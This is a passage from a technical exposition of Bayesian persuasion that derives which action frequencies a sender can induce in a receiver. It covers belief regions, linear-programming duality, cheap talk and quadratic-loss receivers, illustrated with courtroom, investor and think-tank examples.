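| State | Spread evenly: 1, 2, 3 | Errors of state 1 all sent to action 2: 1, 2, 3 |
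|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

The entries are the probabilities of recommending actions 1, 2 and 3 in each state. Under the even rule, a receiver who hears any recommendation gives it a 40 percent chance of being correct and each alternative 30 percent, so he follows it. Under the other rule, a receiver who hears "2" gives state 1 a probability of 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, and state 2 only 0.31, so he takes action 1 instead. The resulting probabilities of the correct action are 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and 0.4 in state 3, whereas the sender planned for 0.4 in each of the first two states.

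### How wrong the receiver can be

We can also read the feasibility condition as a budget for mistakes. Let e_k = p_k − D_k be the joint probability of state k and a wrong action. The condition is then

Σ a_k e_k ≤ Σ a_k p_k − the largest a_k p_k.

A sender whose payoff depends only on the state and on whether the receiver takes the correct action faces another knapsack problem. If she gains h_k from a mistake in state k, she allocates the budget to states in decreasing order of h_k/a_k.

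With priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and all a_k equal to 1, the budget is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is just enough to make the receiver wrong every time in state 1 and right every time in the other two. The values are D = (0, 0.3, 0.2), and the construction divides the errors of state 1 in the ratio 3 to 2:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
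| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the receiver hears "2", states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and when he hears "3", states 1 and 3 are. In both cases he is indifferent between the two matching actions and follows the recommendation. He never takes action 1, although he would choose it with no information and it would be correct half the time. If an indifferent receiver might disobey, the sender can have him choose correctly in 2 percent of state 1 cases. The two errors in state 1 then have probabilities 0.294 and 0.196, and he strictly prefers to follow every recommendation.

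This depends on the other states having enough prior probability. With priors (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the budget is only 0.4, so the receiver must be right in state 1 at least a third of the time. The same calculation applies to the courtroom example, which has two states. The budget there is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the judge can convict at most 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 of innocent defendants.

Unequal stakes change the size of the budget and how the sender can use it. With the priors still at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and matching four times as important in state 3, a = (1, 1, 4). The values of a_k p_k are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the budget is 0.8. A mistake in state 3 uses 4 units of the budget per unit of probability, so the sender can make the receiver wrong throughout state 3, which matters most to him, and right everywhere else. She splits the probability of 0.2 in the ratio 5 to 3, recommending action 1 with joint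 probability 0.125 and action 2 with 0.075. The receiver is indifferent after either recommendation, because 1 × 0.5 from action 1 equals 4 × 0.125 from action 3, and 1 × 0.3 from action 2 equals 4 × 0.075 from action 3.

### When only accuracy matters

Some senders care about nothing except how often the receiver is right. Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2025), in *Selling Information to a Competitor*, study a firm that sells information to a rival with two possible states and two actions. The buyer believes that state 1 has probability θ and gets 1 for matching the state. If the information makes him right with probability q₀ in state 0 and q₁ in state 1, its value to him is

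(1 − θ)q₀ + θq₁ − max(θ, 1 − θ).

The feasibility condition is that this value is not negative. The seller loses τ for each unit she adds to the buyer's accuracy, and the buyer pays at most 1 for that unit, so she can profit only if τ is below 1.

When τ is below 1, the seller should also raise both correct-action probabilities by the same amount until one of them reaches 1. For a buyer with θ = 1/2, information with probabilities (0.8, 0.3) makes him right 55 percent of the time and is worth 0.05. Raising both by 0.2 gives (1, 0.5), which makes him right 75 percent of the time and is worth 0.25. She can charge 0.2 more and lose only 0.2τ to competition. Other types of buyer are no more willing to buy at the new price, because the accuracy of anyone who follows the recommendations rises by 0.2, the same as the price.

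### A sender who cares which mistake the receiver makes

The think tank in the politician's example prefers some policies to others, whatever the state, and correct-action probabilities don't tell it how often she will adopt each one. Return to priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with all a_k equal to 1, and let D = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The sum is 0.6, so these values are feasible. Two obedient rules that produce them are:

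| State | Rule A: actions 1, 2, 3 | Rule B: actions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Frequency | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

In every column the correct state is at least as likely as any other, so the receiver obeys both rules. He is right equally often in each state under both rules, and his expected payoff is the same. But he takes action 3 in 30 percent of cases under rule A and 60 percent under rule B, so a sender who wants action 3 would value rule B twice as highly even though the D_k are the same.

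So Vohra and colleagues use the D_k only as a step in deriving their conditions on action frequencies. Doval and colleagues study general payoffs, where a single comparison with the no-information payoff is not enough.

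## How often each of several actions can be induced

The think tank that advises the politician cares which policy she adopts, not whether it suits the crisis. Its payoff is Σ v(a)z_a, where v(a) is the value it puts on action a and z_a is the frequency of that action. Since the payoff depends only on these frequencies, the remaining problem is to find which lists of frequencies are feasible.

### Belief regions

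An action's belief region is the set of beliefs at which that action is best for the receiver. In the courtroom example, the region for acquittal is all probabilities of guilt from 0 to 0.5, and the region for conviction is all probabilities from 0.5 to 1.

Suppose an obedient rule recommends action a with frequency z_a and leaves the receiver with the posterior μ_a. Obedience means that μ_a lies in the region of a, and Bayes' rule means that the posteriors average to the prior:

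Σ z_a μ_a = p.

Conversely, if we can pick one belief from each region so that their average, weighted by the action frequencies, is p, those beliefs define an obedient rule with the required frequencies. So Doval and colleagues describe the priors consistent with given frequencies as a weighted sum of the regions, which is the set of all averages we can form this way.

In the courtroom, if the judge convicts with frequency z, the average posterior can be as low as 0 × (1 − z) + 0.5z and as high as 0.5(1 − z) + z. The prior of 0.3 lies in this range exactly when z ≤ 0.6. With two states, the posteriors at which each action is optimal form an interval. For any number of actions, a set of frequencies can therefore be induced exactly when the prior lies between the lowest and highest averages.

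The same calculation applies to several decisions that rest on one signal, because Doval and colleagues treat each combination of choices as a single action. If the judge also awards damages whenever the probability of guilt is at least 0.25, the judge chooses "neither" below 0.25, "damages only" from 0.25 to 0.5, and "both" from 0.5 up. If z_d and z_c are the frequencies of "damages only" and "both", the lowest possible average probability of guilt is 0.25z_d + 0.5z_c, which must not exceed the prior of 0.3. A prosecutor who cared about only one decision could get 60 percent of defendants convicted or damages awarded against all of them. A single investigation can't do both, since z_c = 0.6 requires z_d = 0. If the prosecutor settles for convicting 20 percent, damages can be awarded in every case.

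### Testing frequencies with bets

With more than two states, we need a way of checking whether the prior lies in the weighted sum without drawing it. Imagine a bet that pays c(s) in state s, where c(s) may be negative. Its expected value at the prior is Σ c(s)p(s). Because the posteriors average to the prior, the expected values after the various recommendations average to the same number. After recommendation a, the expected value can be no higher than h(a), the most that the bet is worth at any belief in the region of a. Feasible frequencies therefore satisfy, for every bet,

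Σ z_a h(a) ≥ Σ c(s)p(s).

The function that assigns h(a) to each bet is called the region's support function. Each region has flat sides, so a bet is worth most at one of the region's corners, and we can find h(a) by checking them.

Passing the test for every bet is also sufficient. The weighted sum is a convex set, so if the prior lay outside it, a flat surface would separate the two. A bet whose value is constant along that surface and rises toward the prior's side would be worth more at the prior than anywhere in the set, so the frequencies would fail the test for that bet.

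Theorem 1 of *Revealed Information* reduces the infinitely many bets to a finite list. Each flat face of the weighted sum corresponds to one bet, which is worth the same everywhere on the face and less in the rest of the set. Every bet is worth most on some corner, edge or face of each region. A bet belongs on the list if no other bet is worth most on the same corner, edge or face of every region, apart from those we get by rescaling it or adding a constant. The list depends on the receiver's payoffs and on which actions he takes at all, but not on how often he takes them. A designer can therefore work it out once and obtain inequalities that are linear in both the frequencies and the prior. The theorem does not give the list explicitly, and finding the bets can be hard when there are many states.

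### Up to three states

With three states, the regions are polygons. Every edge of a sum of polygons is parallel to an edge of one of them, so the regions' own edges supply the whole list of bets. This gives the closed form in Theorem 2, which has two kinds of conditions:

- beliefs: for each state s, Σ z_a m_a(s) ≤ p(s), where m_a(s) is the lowest probability of s at which action a is best;
- payoffs: for each action i that the receiver takes and each alternative k, Σ z_a M_a ≥ the expected advantage of k over i at the prior, where M_a is the largest such advantage at any belief in the region of a.

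The payoff condition includes recommendations of actions other than i and k. Obeying a recommendation of a third action doesn't restrict how the receiver ranks i against k, but his expected payoff difference between i and k must still average, across all recommendations, to its value at the prior.

Take the matching problem with three states and equal stakes, where the receiver wants to guess the most likely state. Action i can be best only if state i has probability at least 1/3, so the belief conditions are z_i ≤ 3p_i. The advantage of k over i is μ_k − μ_i. At most, it is 0 when the receiver takes i, 1 when he takes k, and 1/2 when he takes the third action j, because μ_k cannot then exceed μ_j. The payoff conditions are

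p_k − p_i ≤ z_k + z_j/2.

An outside analyst can also use these conditions to bound a receiver's prior from how often he takes each action. If he takes each action a third of the time, his prior puts at least 1/9 on each state, and no two of its probabilities differ by more than 1/2.

For the priors (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), most of the conditions are redundant, and three remain besides the requirement that the frequencies be non-negative and add up to 1:

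- z₁ ≤ 0.6;
- z₂ + z₃/2 ≥ 0.3;
- z₂ + z₁/2 ≥ 0.2.

They define a polygon with five corners. A sender with values v = (1, 0, 0.8) for the three actions would compare them:

| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

At the sender's best corner, the receiver takes her favourite action less often than he could be induced to. Without information, he would always take action 2, which is worth nothing to her.

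### Why four states can need another inequality

With four states the regions are solids, and a sum of solids can have a face that none of them has. Adding an edge of one solid to a non-parallel edge of another gives a parallelogram, which may be a face of the sum.

That happens in the example from *Revealed Information* with four equally likely states and gains from acting of (−9, −5, −1, 5). Let z be the frequency of acting. The bet for the payoff condition pays the receiver's gain from not acting, (9, 5, 1, −5). It is worth at most 9 when he doesn't act and at most 0 when he does, so the test is 9(1 − z) ≥ 2.5, or z ≤ 0.722. The other conditions of Theorem 2 are looser.

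The greedy rule, however, reached only 0.70, and by a duality argument no rule does better. The gap arises because the bet reaches its maximum of 9 only if the receiver is certain of state 1. At z = 0.722 he would have to be certain of state 1 in 27.8 percent of cases, but its prior is only 25 percent.

The missing bet pays (5, 5, 1, −5). When the receiver doesn't act, it is worth at most 5, at any mixture of states 1 and 2. When he acts, it is worth at most 0, at the beliefs where he is indifferent and rules out state 1. These are the two edges that produce the new face. The value of the bet at the prior is (5 + 5 + 1 − 5)/4 = 1.5, so the test is

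5(1 − z) ≥ 1.5,

which gives z ≤ 0.70. Under the greedy rule, the posterior after "don't act" is 5/6 on state 1 and 1/6 on state 2, and after "act" the receiver is indifferent and rules out state 1. Both posteriors lie on the two edges, so the test holds with equality.

*The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (Doval and Eilat, 2023) stated that the belief and payoff conditions are sufficient for any number of states. This example is a counterexample to that theorem, because a frequency of 0.71 satisfies all of those conditions but no signal can produce it.

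### One function of the state

In many problems a single function of the state determines how attractive a higher action is. Order the actions from 1 to J, and suppose that moving from action j to action j + 1 changes the receiver's payoff in state s by

γ_j d(s) + κ_j, with γ_j > 0.

Doval and colleagues call such payoff differences affine. They also assume that each further step is worth less than the one before and that no belief leaves the receiver indifferent among three actions. The receiver then prefers action j + 1 to action j when the expected value of d is above t_j = −κ_j/γ_j, so he takes action j when it lies between t_{j−1} and t_j. Every problem with two actions has this form, with d equal to the gain from acting and a single threshold at zero. Problems with quadratic payoffs also have this form.

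Theorem 3 says that the frequencies are feasible exactly when, for every value D that d takes in some state,

Σ z_j min(t_j, D) ≥ Σ p(s) min(d(s), D), and

Σ z_j max(t_{j−1}, D) ≤ Σ p(s) max(d(s), D),

with t₀ = −∞ and t_J = +∞. It is easy to see why feasible frequencies satisfy the first inequality. Replacing the separate values of d by their average can only raise the average of min(d, D), because that function is concave, and after recommendation j the average of d is at most t_j. The second inequality follows in the same way from a convex function. The harder part of the theorem is that no other inequalities are necessary. There are at most two for each state, however many actions the receiver has.

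With two actions and D = −5, the second inequality becomes −5(1 − z) ≤ −1.5, the missing one. The value −5 belongs to state 2, where the greedy rule runs out of slack.

Now let the investor with d = (−9, −5, −1, 5) choose between investing nothing, half or the full amount. Going from half to full changes his payoff by d(s), and going from nothing to half changes it by d(s) + 2, perhaps because of tax relief on the first part. The thresholds are −2 and 0. Of the eight inequalities, only two matter:

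- D = −9: 9z_none + 2z_half ≥ 2.5;
- D = −5: 5z_none + 2z_half ≥ 1.5.

The sender can choose three frequencies subject to two inequalities instead of solving a program with twelve variables. If she gets 1 from full investment and nothing from half, she should choose z = (0.3, 0, 0.7). If half investment is instead worth 0.7 to her, she does better with (0.25, 0.125, 0.625), which gives her a payoff of 0.7125. To achieve these frequencies, she discloses state 1 completely and makes the investor indifferent between two actions after each of the other recommendations.

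The inequalities also show that every feasible list of frequencies remains feasible if a new prior spreads the values of d further apart without changing their mean, since the sender then has more to reveal. This spread lowers the average of min(d, D) and raises the average of max(d, D).

Theorem 4 covers payoffs where moving up one action gives the receiver a fixed loss in low states and a fixed gain in high ones. A penalty proportional to the number of steps between the receiver's action and the best one is a limiting case. In these cases, the payoff conditions for neighbouring actions are sufficient for any number of states.

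### Eliminating the signal by linear programming

Vohra and colleagues instead project the table x(s, a) onto the frequencies, without using belief regions. They do this by adding up the table's constraints, weighted by multipliers chosen so that x cancels.

By Farkas' lemma, if z satisfies every inequality we can obtain by cancelling x, then some obedient table has the frequencies z. According to the lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when we can combine its inequalities, with non-negative multipliers, into an impossible one such as 0 ≤ −1. If no obedient table had the frequencies z, there would be multipliers that cancel x and leave an inequality that z violates. But z satisfies every such inequality, so the table must exist.

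In persuasion, the combinations look like this. Give each state's prior constraint a multiplier c(s), of either sign, and give each obedience comparison of a with a′ a multiplier λ(a, a′) ≥ 0. Then find a number h(a) for each action such that, in every state,

c(s) + Σ λ(a, a′)[u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≤ h(a),

where the sum runs over the alternatives a′. If we multiply by x(s, a) and add over all states and actions, the obedience terms contribute a non-negative amount, and what remains is Σ c(s)p(s) ≤ Σ h(a)z_a.

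This is the earlier test with bets, with the multipliers c(s) as the payouts. By linear-programming duality, the smallest possible h(a) is the most that the bet is worth in the region of a. The multipliers also provide a short proof that a frequency is too high, which anyone can check without knowing how we found c. In the four-state example, let c = (5, 5, 1, −5). For "act", a multiplier of 1 on obedience adds the receiver's gains of (−9, −5, −1, 5) to c. The sum is (−4, 0, 0, 0), so h = 0. For "don't act", no multiplier is needed and h = 5.

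Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard procedure, finds a finite set of multipliers that generates all the others. Vohra and colleagues call the computation "straightforward but tedious" and instead look for problems with enough structure to guess the answer.

After suitable scaling, the multiplier λ(a, a′) on obedience can be read as the probability that the receiver switches to a′ when he had intended to take a. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, use such deviation rules to study an analyst who sees only action frequencies and doesn't know the prior. The frequencies are impossible for a rational receiver exactly when some deviation rule would raise his average payoff even if, for each action, the state were the one in which switching helps him least. With a single decision, this test excludes only actions that are worse in every state than some other action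 or random mixture of actions. Every remaining action is best at some belief, and the prior could be the average of those beliefs, weighted by the frequencies.

Sequences of decisions are more restrictive. In one example, a project needs two rounds of investment at a cost of 1 each and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise. At most two thirds of firms can invest in the first round and then pull out. Those firms lose 1 each and the others gain at most 2 each, so if the share were higher, firms would lose money on average and do better never to invest.

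### The largest frequency of a set of actions

For the matching problem, Vohra and colleagues find bounds by treating the signal as a shipping problem. Let D_j again be the joint probability that the state is j and the receiver correctly takes action j, and let a_j be the stake in state j. Each state j has probability p_j − D_j left to ship to the wrong actions, and each action i needs z_i − D_i more to reach its frequency z_i. Obedience caps the probability shipped from state j to action i at a_i D_i/a_j.

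David Gale proved in 1957 when such a shipping problem has a solution. For every set A of actions, the amount the actions in A need must not exceed the most that all the states together can send to them:

Σ (z_i − D_i) ≤ Σ_j min{p_j − D_j, Σ a_i D_i/a_j}.

Here A can be any subset of the actions, the sums over i run over the actions in A, and the inner sum leaves out i = j.

Let f(A) be the largest total frequency with which an obedient receiver can take actions in A. States that match an action in A can contribute at most their whole prior. A state j outside A can contribute at most its prior p_j, and also at most the total capacity of its routes into A. The capacities are largest when the receiver is always right in the states that match A, so

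f(A) = Σ_{i in A} p_i + Σ_{j not in A} min{p_j, Σ_{i in A} a_i p_i/a_j}.

The sender reaches this bound by always recommending the correct action in the states that match A and moving as much probability as possible from the other states to actions in A. If any probability is left in one of those other states, she recommends that state's own action, which the receiver follows. In the courtroom, f({convict}) = 0.3 + min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.6. With priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and stakes (1, 1, 4), f({1}) = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.925. The last term is below state 3's prior of 0.2 because the receiver's stake in that state is so high that the sender can recommend action 1 there only part of the time.

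Feasible frequencies must satisfy Σ_{i in A} z_i ≤ f(A) for every set A. These bounds fully describe the feasible set when there are two actions, since they give both ends of an interval, but not when there are three. Similar inequalities do give a full description for auctions.

With the earlier priors (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and equal stakes, the bounds are f({1}) = 0.6 and f({3}) = 0.8, and f equals 1 for every other non-empty set. The frequencies (0.6, 0, 0.4) satisfy all of these bounds but cannot be induced. State 1 has a prior of only 0.2, so the receiver can take action 1 in 60 percent of cases only if his belief in those cases is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This uses up all of state 1 and 0.2 each of states 2 and 3, leaving 0.3 of state 2 and 0.1 of state 3. In the other 40 percent of cases, the receiver therefore gives state 2 a probability of 3/4 and takes action 2 instead of action 3. This is quicker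 to see from the payoff condition z₂ + z₃/2 ≥ 0.3, which fails because its left-hand side is 0.2.

The bounds fail because f(A) uses the most favourable list of correct-action probabilities for each set A separately, whereas Gale's condition is exact for one given list. Inducing action 1 with frequency 0.6 requires D₃ ≤ 0.1, because state 3 has to supply mistaken recommendations of action 1. Avoiding action 2 altogether requires D₃ = 0.3, because the sender can disguise state 2 only behind correct recommendations of actions 1 and 3, so no signal can induce action 1 with frequency 0.6 and also avoid action 2.

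If the receiver never takes action 2, the bounds f(A) allow any z₁ between 0.2 and 0.6, but the only feasible frequencies are (0.4, 0, 0.6). Relying on these bounds, a sender with values (1, 0, 0.8) would choose (0.6, 0, 0.4) and expect 0.92. No signal produces those frequencies, and the most she can get is 0.88. A sender who values all the actions in one set A equally, and the rest at zero, can rely on f(A), because her best payoff is proportional to it.

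### Recovering the signal

Once the designer has chosen feasible frequencies, she looks for a belief in each action's region so that the weighted average is the prior. This is a small linear program, and in simple cases she can do it by hand. The probability of recommending a in state s is then

z_a μ_a(s)/p(s).

Take the corner (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) of the feasible polygon. As before, the belief after "1" has to be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which leaves 0.3 of state 2 and 0.1 of state 3. The receiver takes action 3 only if state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, so a frequency of 0.2 requires the belief (0, 1/2, 1/2). The remaining 0.2 is all state 2. Bayes' rule turns these beliefs into a signal:

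| State | Recommend 1 | Recommend 2 | Recommend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The beliefs are unique at a corner like this, but many choices of beliefs work for frequencies in the interior of the polygon. There, the designer can choose beliefs at which the receiver strictly prefers each recommended action.

Sometimes the posteriors are fixed in advance, for example by an investigation already under way, and we want to know which action frequencies they can produce. A posterior determines the action only if a single action is best there. Otherwise the action depends on how the receiver breaks ties. Doval and colleagues prove that given posteriors can produce the frequencies z exactly when, for every set of actions, the total frequency of the set is at least the total probability of the posteriors whose best actions all belong to the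 set. Suppose the posterior is (1/2, 1/2, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 1/2, 1/2) with probability 0.6. The condition then reduces to z₁ ≤ 0.4 and z₃ ≤ 0.6, so the same signal can produce anything from (0.4, 0, 0.6) to (0, 1, 0), depending on how the receiver breaks ties.

### A sender who cannot commit

The bounds f(A) are enough to describe what a sender without commitment can do, though they are too weak for a committed sender. In cheap talk, the sender learns the state and then sends any message she likes, and the message itself does not affect payoffs. If her payoff depends only on the action, every message she sends in equilibrium must give her the same expected payoff, since otherwise she would always send the best one.

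The prosecutor therefore gets nothing from cheap talk. More generally, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that a sender can make herself credible by degrading the information that favours her. A signal secures a payoff Q if every action it recommends gives her at least Q. They prove that if a signal secures Q, and Q is at least what she gets when the receiver learns nothing, then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives her Q. The idea is to make each message that would give her more than Q less informative, moving the receiver's belief back towards the prior until he is willing to choose an action, or a mixture of actions, worth exactly Q to her. Such a belief exists because she would get no more than Q at the prior.

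Vohra and colleagues combine this theorem with f(A). They rank the actions by their value to the sender and add them to A one at a time, starting with her favourite, until f(A) = 1. Some signal then recommends only actions in A, so it secures the value of the last action added. The sender cannot do better, because in an equilibrium worth Q, each message must sometimes lead the receiver to take an action worth Q or more. A signal recommending only such actions is obedient, so f equals 1 for the set of actions worth at least Q.

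Consider again the sender with values (1, 0, 0.8) and priors (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Since f({1}) = 0.6, she adds action 3, and f({1, 3}) = 1. Cheap talk can therefore pay her 0.8. One equilibrium uses two messages:

| Message | sent in | belief | receiver's choice | sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | state 1 always, state 2 with probability 0.4 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | action 1 with probability 0.8, action 2 with probability 0.2 | 0.8 |
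| N | state 3 always, state 2 with probability 0.6 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | action 3 | 0.8 |

The receiver is indifferent between the two most likely states after either message, so his choices are optimal. The sender gets 0.8 from either message and has no reason to depart from the rule in any state. She would get 0.88 with commitment, so commitment would raise her payoff by 0.08, compared with 0.6 for the prosecutor.

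The condition for stopping follows from the formula for f(A). It equals 1 exactly when every state outside A can send its whole prior to the actions in A, which means that

a_j p_j ≤ Σ_{i in A} a_i p_i for every j outside A.

A state's weight is its prior times its stake. The sender stops adding states to A as soon as their combined weight is at least that of the heaviest state left out. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.5, but 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 is enough.

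The paper's condition also requires the sum on the right to be at most the smallest a_i p_i in A. This can't be correct when A contains two or more actions, because a sum of positive numbers is larger than any one of them. In the example, it would require 0.5 ≤ 0.2, and no set of actions would satisfy the condition, even though the equilibrium in the table exists. The argument doesn't use this requirement, and it should be dropped.

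Stakes can change what a think tank can secure without commitment. With priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and stakes (1, 1, 4), the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and an uninformed politician would choose policy 3. The first two weights sum to 0.8, which equals the third, so a think tank that ranks the policies 1, 2, 3 can secure the value of policy 2. If the stake in state 3 were 4.5, that state's weight would be 0.9, and the think tank could secure only the value of policy 3.

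The largest cheap-talk payoff also has a geometric description. Lipnowski and Ravid plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and use the quasiconcave envelope in place of the concave envelope. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) formally defines the quasiconcave envelope as the lowest quasiconcave function that nowhere falls below the plot. A quasiconcave function never falls and then rises again along a straight line. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on, so it is already quasiconcave. The envelope is therefore the same as the payoff, which is 0 at the prior of 0.3.

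Between these extremes, *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a sender whose rule binds her only with probability ρ and who otherwise chooses the message herself. In each state, she can then recommend actions other than her favourites with joint probability at most ρ times the state's prior. The prosecutor's best signal acquits innocent defendants with joint probability 0.4, so it requires 0.4 ≤ 0.7ρ, or ρ of at least 4/7. With any smaller ρ, the joint probability of innocence and a recommendation to convict would exceed 0.3, the prior probability of guilt, so the judge would ignore the recommendation.

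All these limits assume that the receiver knows how the signal works. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) considers a designer who discloses only some statistics of the signal. The receiver fills in the rest by a fixed rule, such as choosing the belief with the greatest entropy. If the prior and payoffs are rational numbers, this designer can induce with certainty any action that is best at some belief that gives every state positive probability. She could therefore have the judge convict every defendant.

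## Receivers who respond only to the expected state

When the receiver cares only about the expected value of a numerical state, that value determines which belief region he is in. For example, a retailer ordering stock may need to know average demand but not how demand varies around it. In such cases, the sender can choose a distribution of posterior means (the receiver's possible expected states and their probabilities) and then work out the beliefs that produce them.

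### Which payoffs qualify

In their 2023 article, Vohra and colleagues identify the payoffs for which this works. They require that any two beliefs with the same mean lead the receiver to rank all actions, and all random mixtures of actions, in the same way. Theorem 3.1 shows that this holds exactly when his payoff from action a in state s has the form

f(a) + g(a)s + h(s).

The term h(s) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the receiver's choice. For each action, the rest of his payoff is linear in s, so its expected value depends only on the expected state.

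The proof of the converse starts with the line through each action's payoffs in the lowest and highest states. Being certain of a state in between gives the same mean as some mixture of those two, so the receiver must rank the actions there as the lines do. The payoffs in the middle state also can't be a scaled-up version of the lines' values, because the middle state would then count for more than its probability in any belief that mixes it with another state, and the mean alone would no longer determine the ranking.

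The standard example is quadratic loss, −(a − s)² = −a² + 2as − s², under which the receiver chooses the action closest to his posterior mean. A receiver with absolute loss, −|a − s|, instead chooses the median of his belief, so his action can change even when the mean doesn't. Suppose the states and actions are 1, 2 and 3, and compare the beliefs (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Both have a mean of 1.8, so under quadratic loss the receiver takes action 2 at both. Under absolute loss he takes action 1 at the first and action 2 at the second.

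The courtroom and every other two-action problem qualify too, with the receiver's gain from acting as the state.

### Which distributions of means are feasible

A signal can't spread the posterior means further apart than the states. Let F be the prior and G a distribution of posterior means. Some signal produces G exactly when no convex function has a larger expected value under G than under F. This condition is called the convex order, and it implies that G and F have the same mean. Economists call such a G a mean-preserving contraction of F.

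Every signal satisfies the condition, because a convex function's value at the expected state is never more than the function's expected value. David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing experiments gives another way to see this. Every signal is a noisy version of full disclosure, and adding noise to a signal brings the posterior means closer together.

Volker Strassen's 1965 theorem proves the converse. If G is below F in the convex order, there is a joint distribution of two variables, with marginals G and F, such that the expected value of the second given the first always equals the first. Probabilists call this joint distribution a martingale coupling. The sender treats the second variable as the state and sends the first as her message, so a receiver who hears "2.5" expects the state to be 2.5.

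It is enough to compare expected shortfalls instead of testing every convex function. The expected shortfall at a threshold x is the average amount by which a draw falls below x, counting draws above x as zero. As a function of x, it is a convex curve, the integral of the cumulative distribution function up to x. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) uses these curves to describe the distributions of posterior means that a signal can induce. Full disclosure gives the highest curve and no information gives the lowest, and every convex curve between them represents a feasible distribution.

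Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A signal can produce a distribution of posterior means with average 2 if and only if, at every x, the distribution's expected shortfall below x is no larger than the prior's. The prior's shortfall is a straight line between neighbouring states and the other is convex, so it is enough to compare them at the states. Both are 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 3, which leaves x = 2, where the prior's shortfall is 1/3. If the posterior means are 1.25 and 2.75 with equal probability, the shortfall at 2 is 0.375, so no signal can produce them. If they are 1.5 and 2.5 with equal probability, it is 0.25, which is feasible. One signal that produces them sends "low" with probability 3/4 in states 1 and 2, and "high" otherwise.

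### Quadratic loss and finitely many actions

Vohra and colleagues point out that the curves don't describe the sender's problem in terms of what she cares about, which is how often the receiver takes each action. Their Theorem 3.2 does this for quadratic loss. Order the actions a₁ < … < aₙ, and let tᵢ = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 be the cutoff between neighbouring actions, with t₀ = −∞ and tₙ = +∞. The receiver takes action i when his posterior mean is between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. The frequencies z, which add up to 1, are feasible exactly when, for every state r,

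Σ zᵢ max(tᵢ₋₁, r) ≤ Σ p(s) max(s, r), and

Σ zᵢ min(tᵢ, r) ≥ Σ p(s) min(s, r).

These are the inequalities that Doval and colleagues later proved for affine payoff differences, with d(s) = s. The first limits how often the receiver can take high actions, and the second limits how often he can take low ones.

The theorem as printed omits two necessary inequalities, the first for the lowest state and the second for the highest. For example, with states and actions 1, 2 and 3 and equal priors, the frequencies (0, 1/3, 2/3) satisfy all the remaining inequalities, but no signal can produce them. The receiver takes action 2 only if his posterior mean is at least 1.5 and action 3 only if it is at least 2.5, so his posterior means would average at least 13/6, which is above the prior mean of 2. Vohra and colleagues include both inequalities in the special case where actions and states coincide.

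### Three states and three actions

With states and actions 1, 2 and 3, the cutoffs are 1.5 and 2.5. Besides the requirement that the frequencies be non-negative and add up to 1, the theorem comes down to four inequalities:

- z₃ ≤ 2p₃;
- z₂ + 3z₃ ≤ 2p₂ + 4p₃;
- z₁ ≤ 2p₁;
- z₂ + 3z₁ ≤ 2p₂ + 4p₁.

When the priors are equal, the feasible set has corners (0, 1, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 0, 2/3), (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The receiver can therefore take action 3 at most two thirds of the time, and at that maximum he takes action 1 the rest of the time. A message recommending action 3 must leave him with a mean of at least 2.5. State 3 is 0.5 above that cutoff and state 2 is 0.5 below it, so the message can include as much probability from state 2 as from state 3. The sender therefore recommends action 3 in states 2 and 3 and action 1 in state 1.

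After the recommendation "3", the receiver thinks states 2 and 3 are equally likely. Actions 2 and 3 both give him an expected loss of 0.5, so he is willing to follow the recommendation. The average action is 7/3, although the average state is 2, because he rounds the posterior mean of 2.5 up to 3. A sender who wants a high average action benefits from this rounding. If the receiver could choose any number, he would choose the posterior mean, and the average action would be 2 under every signal.

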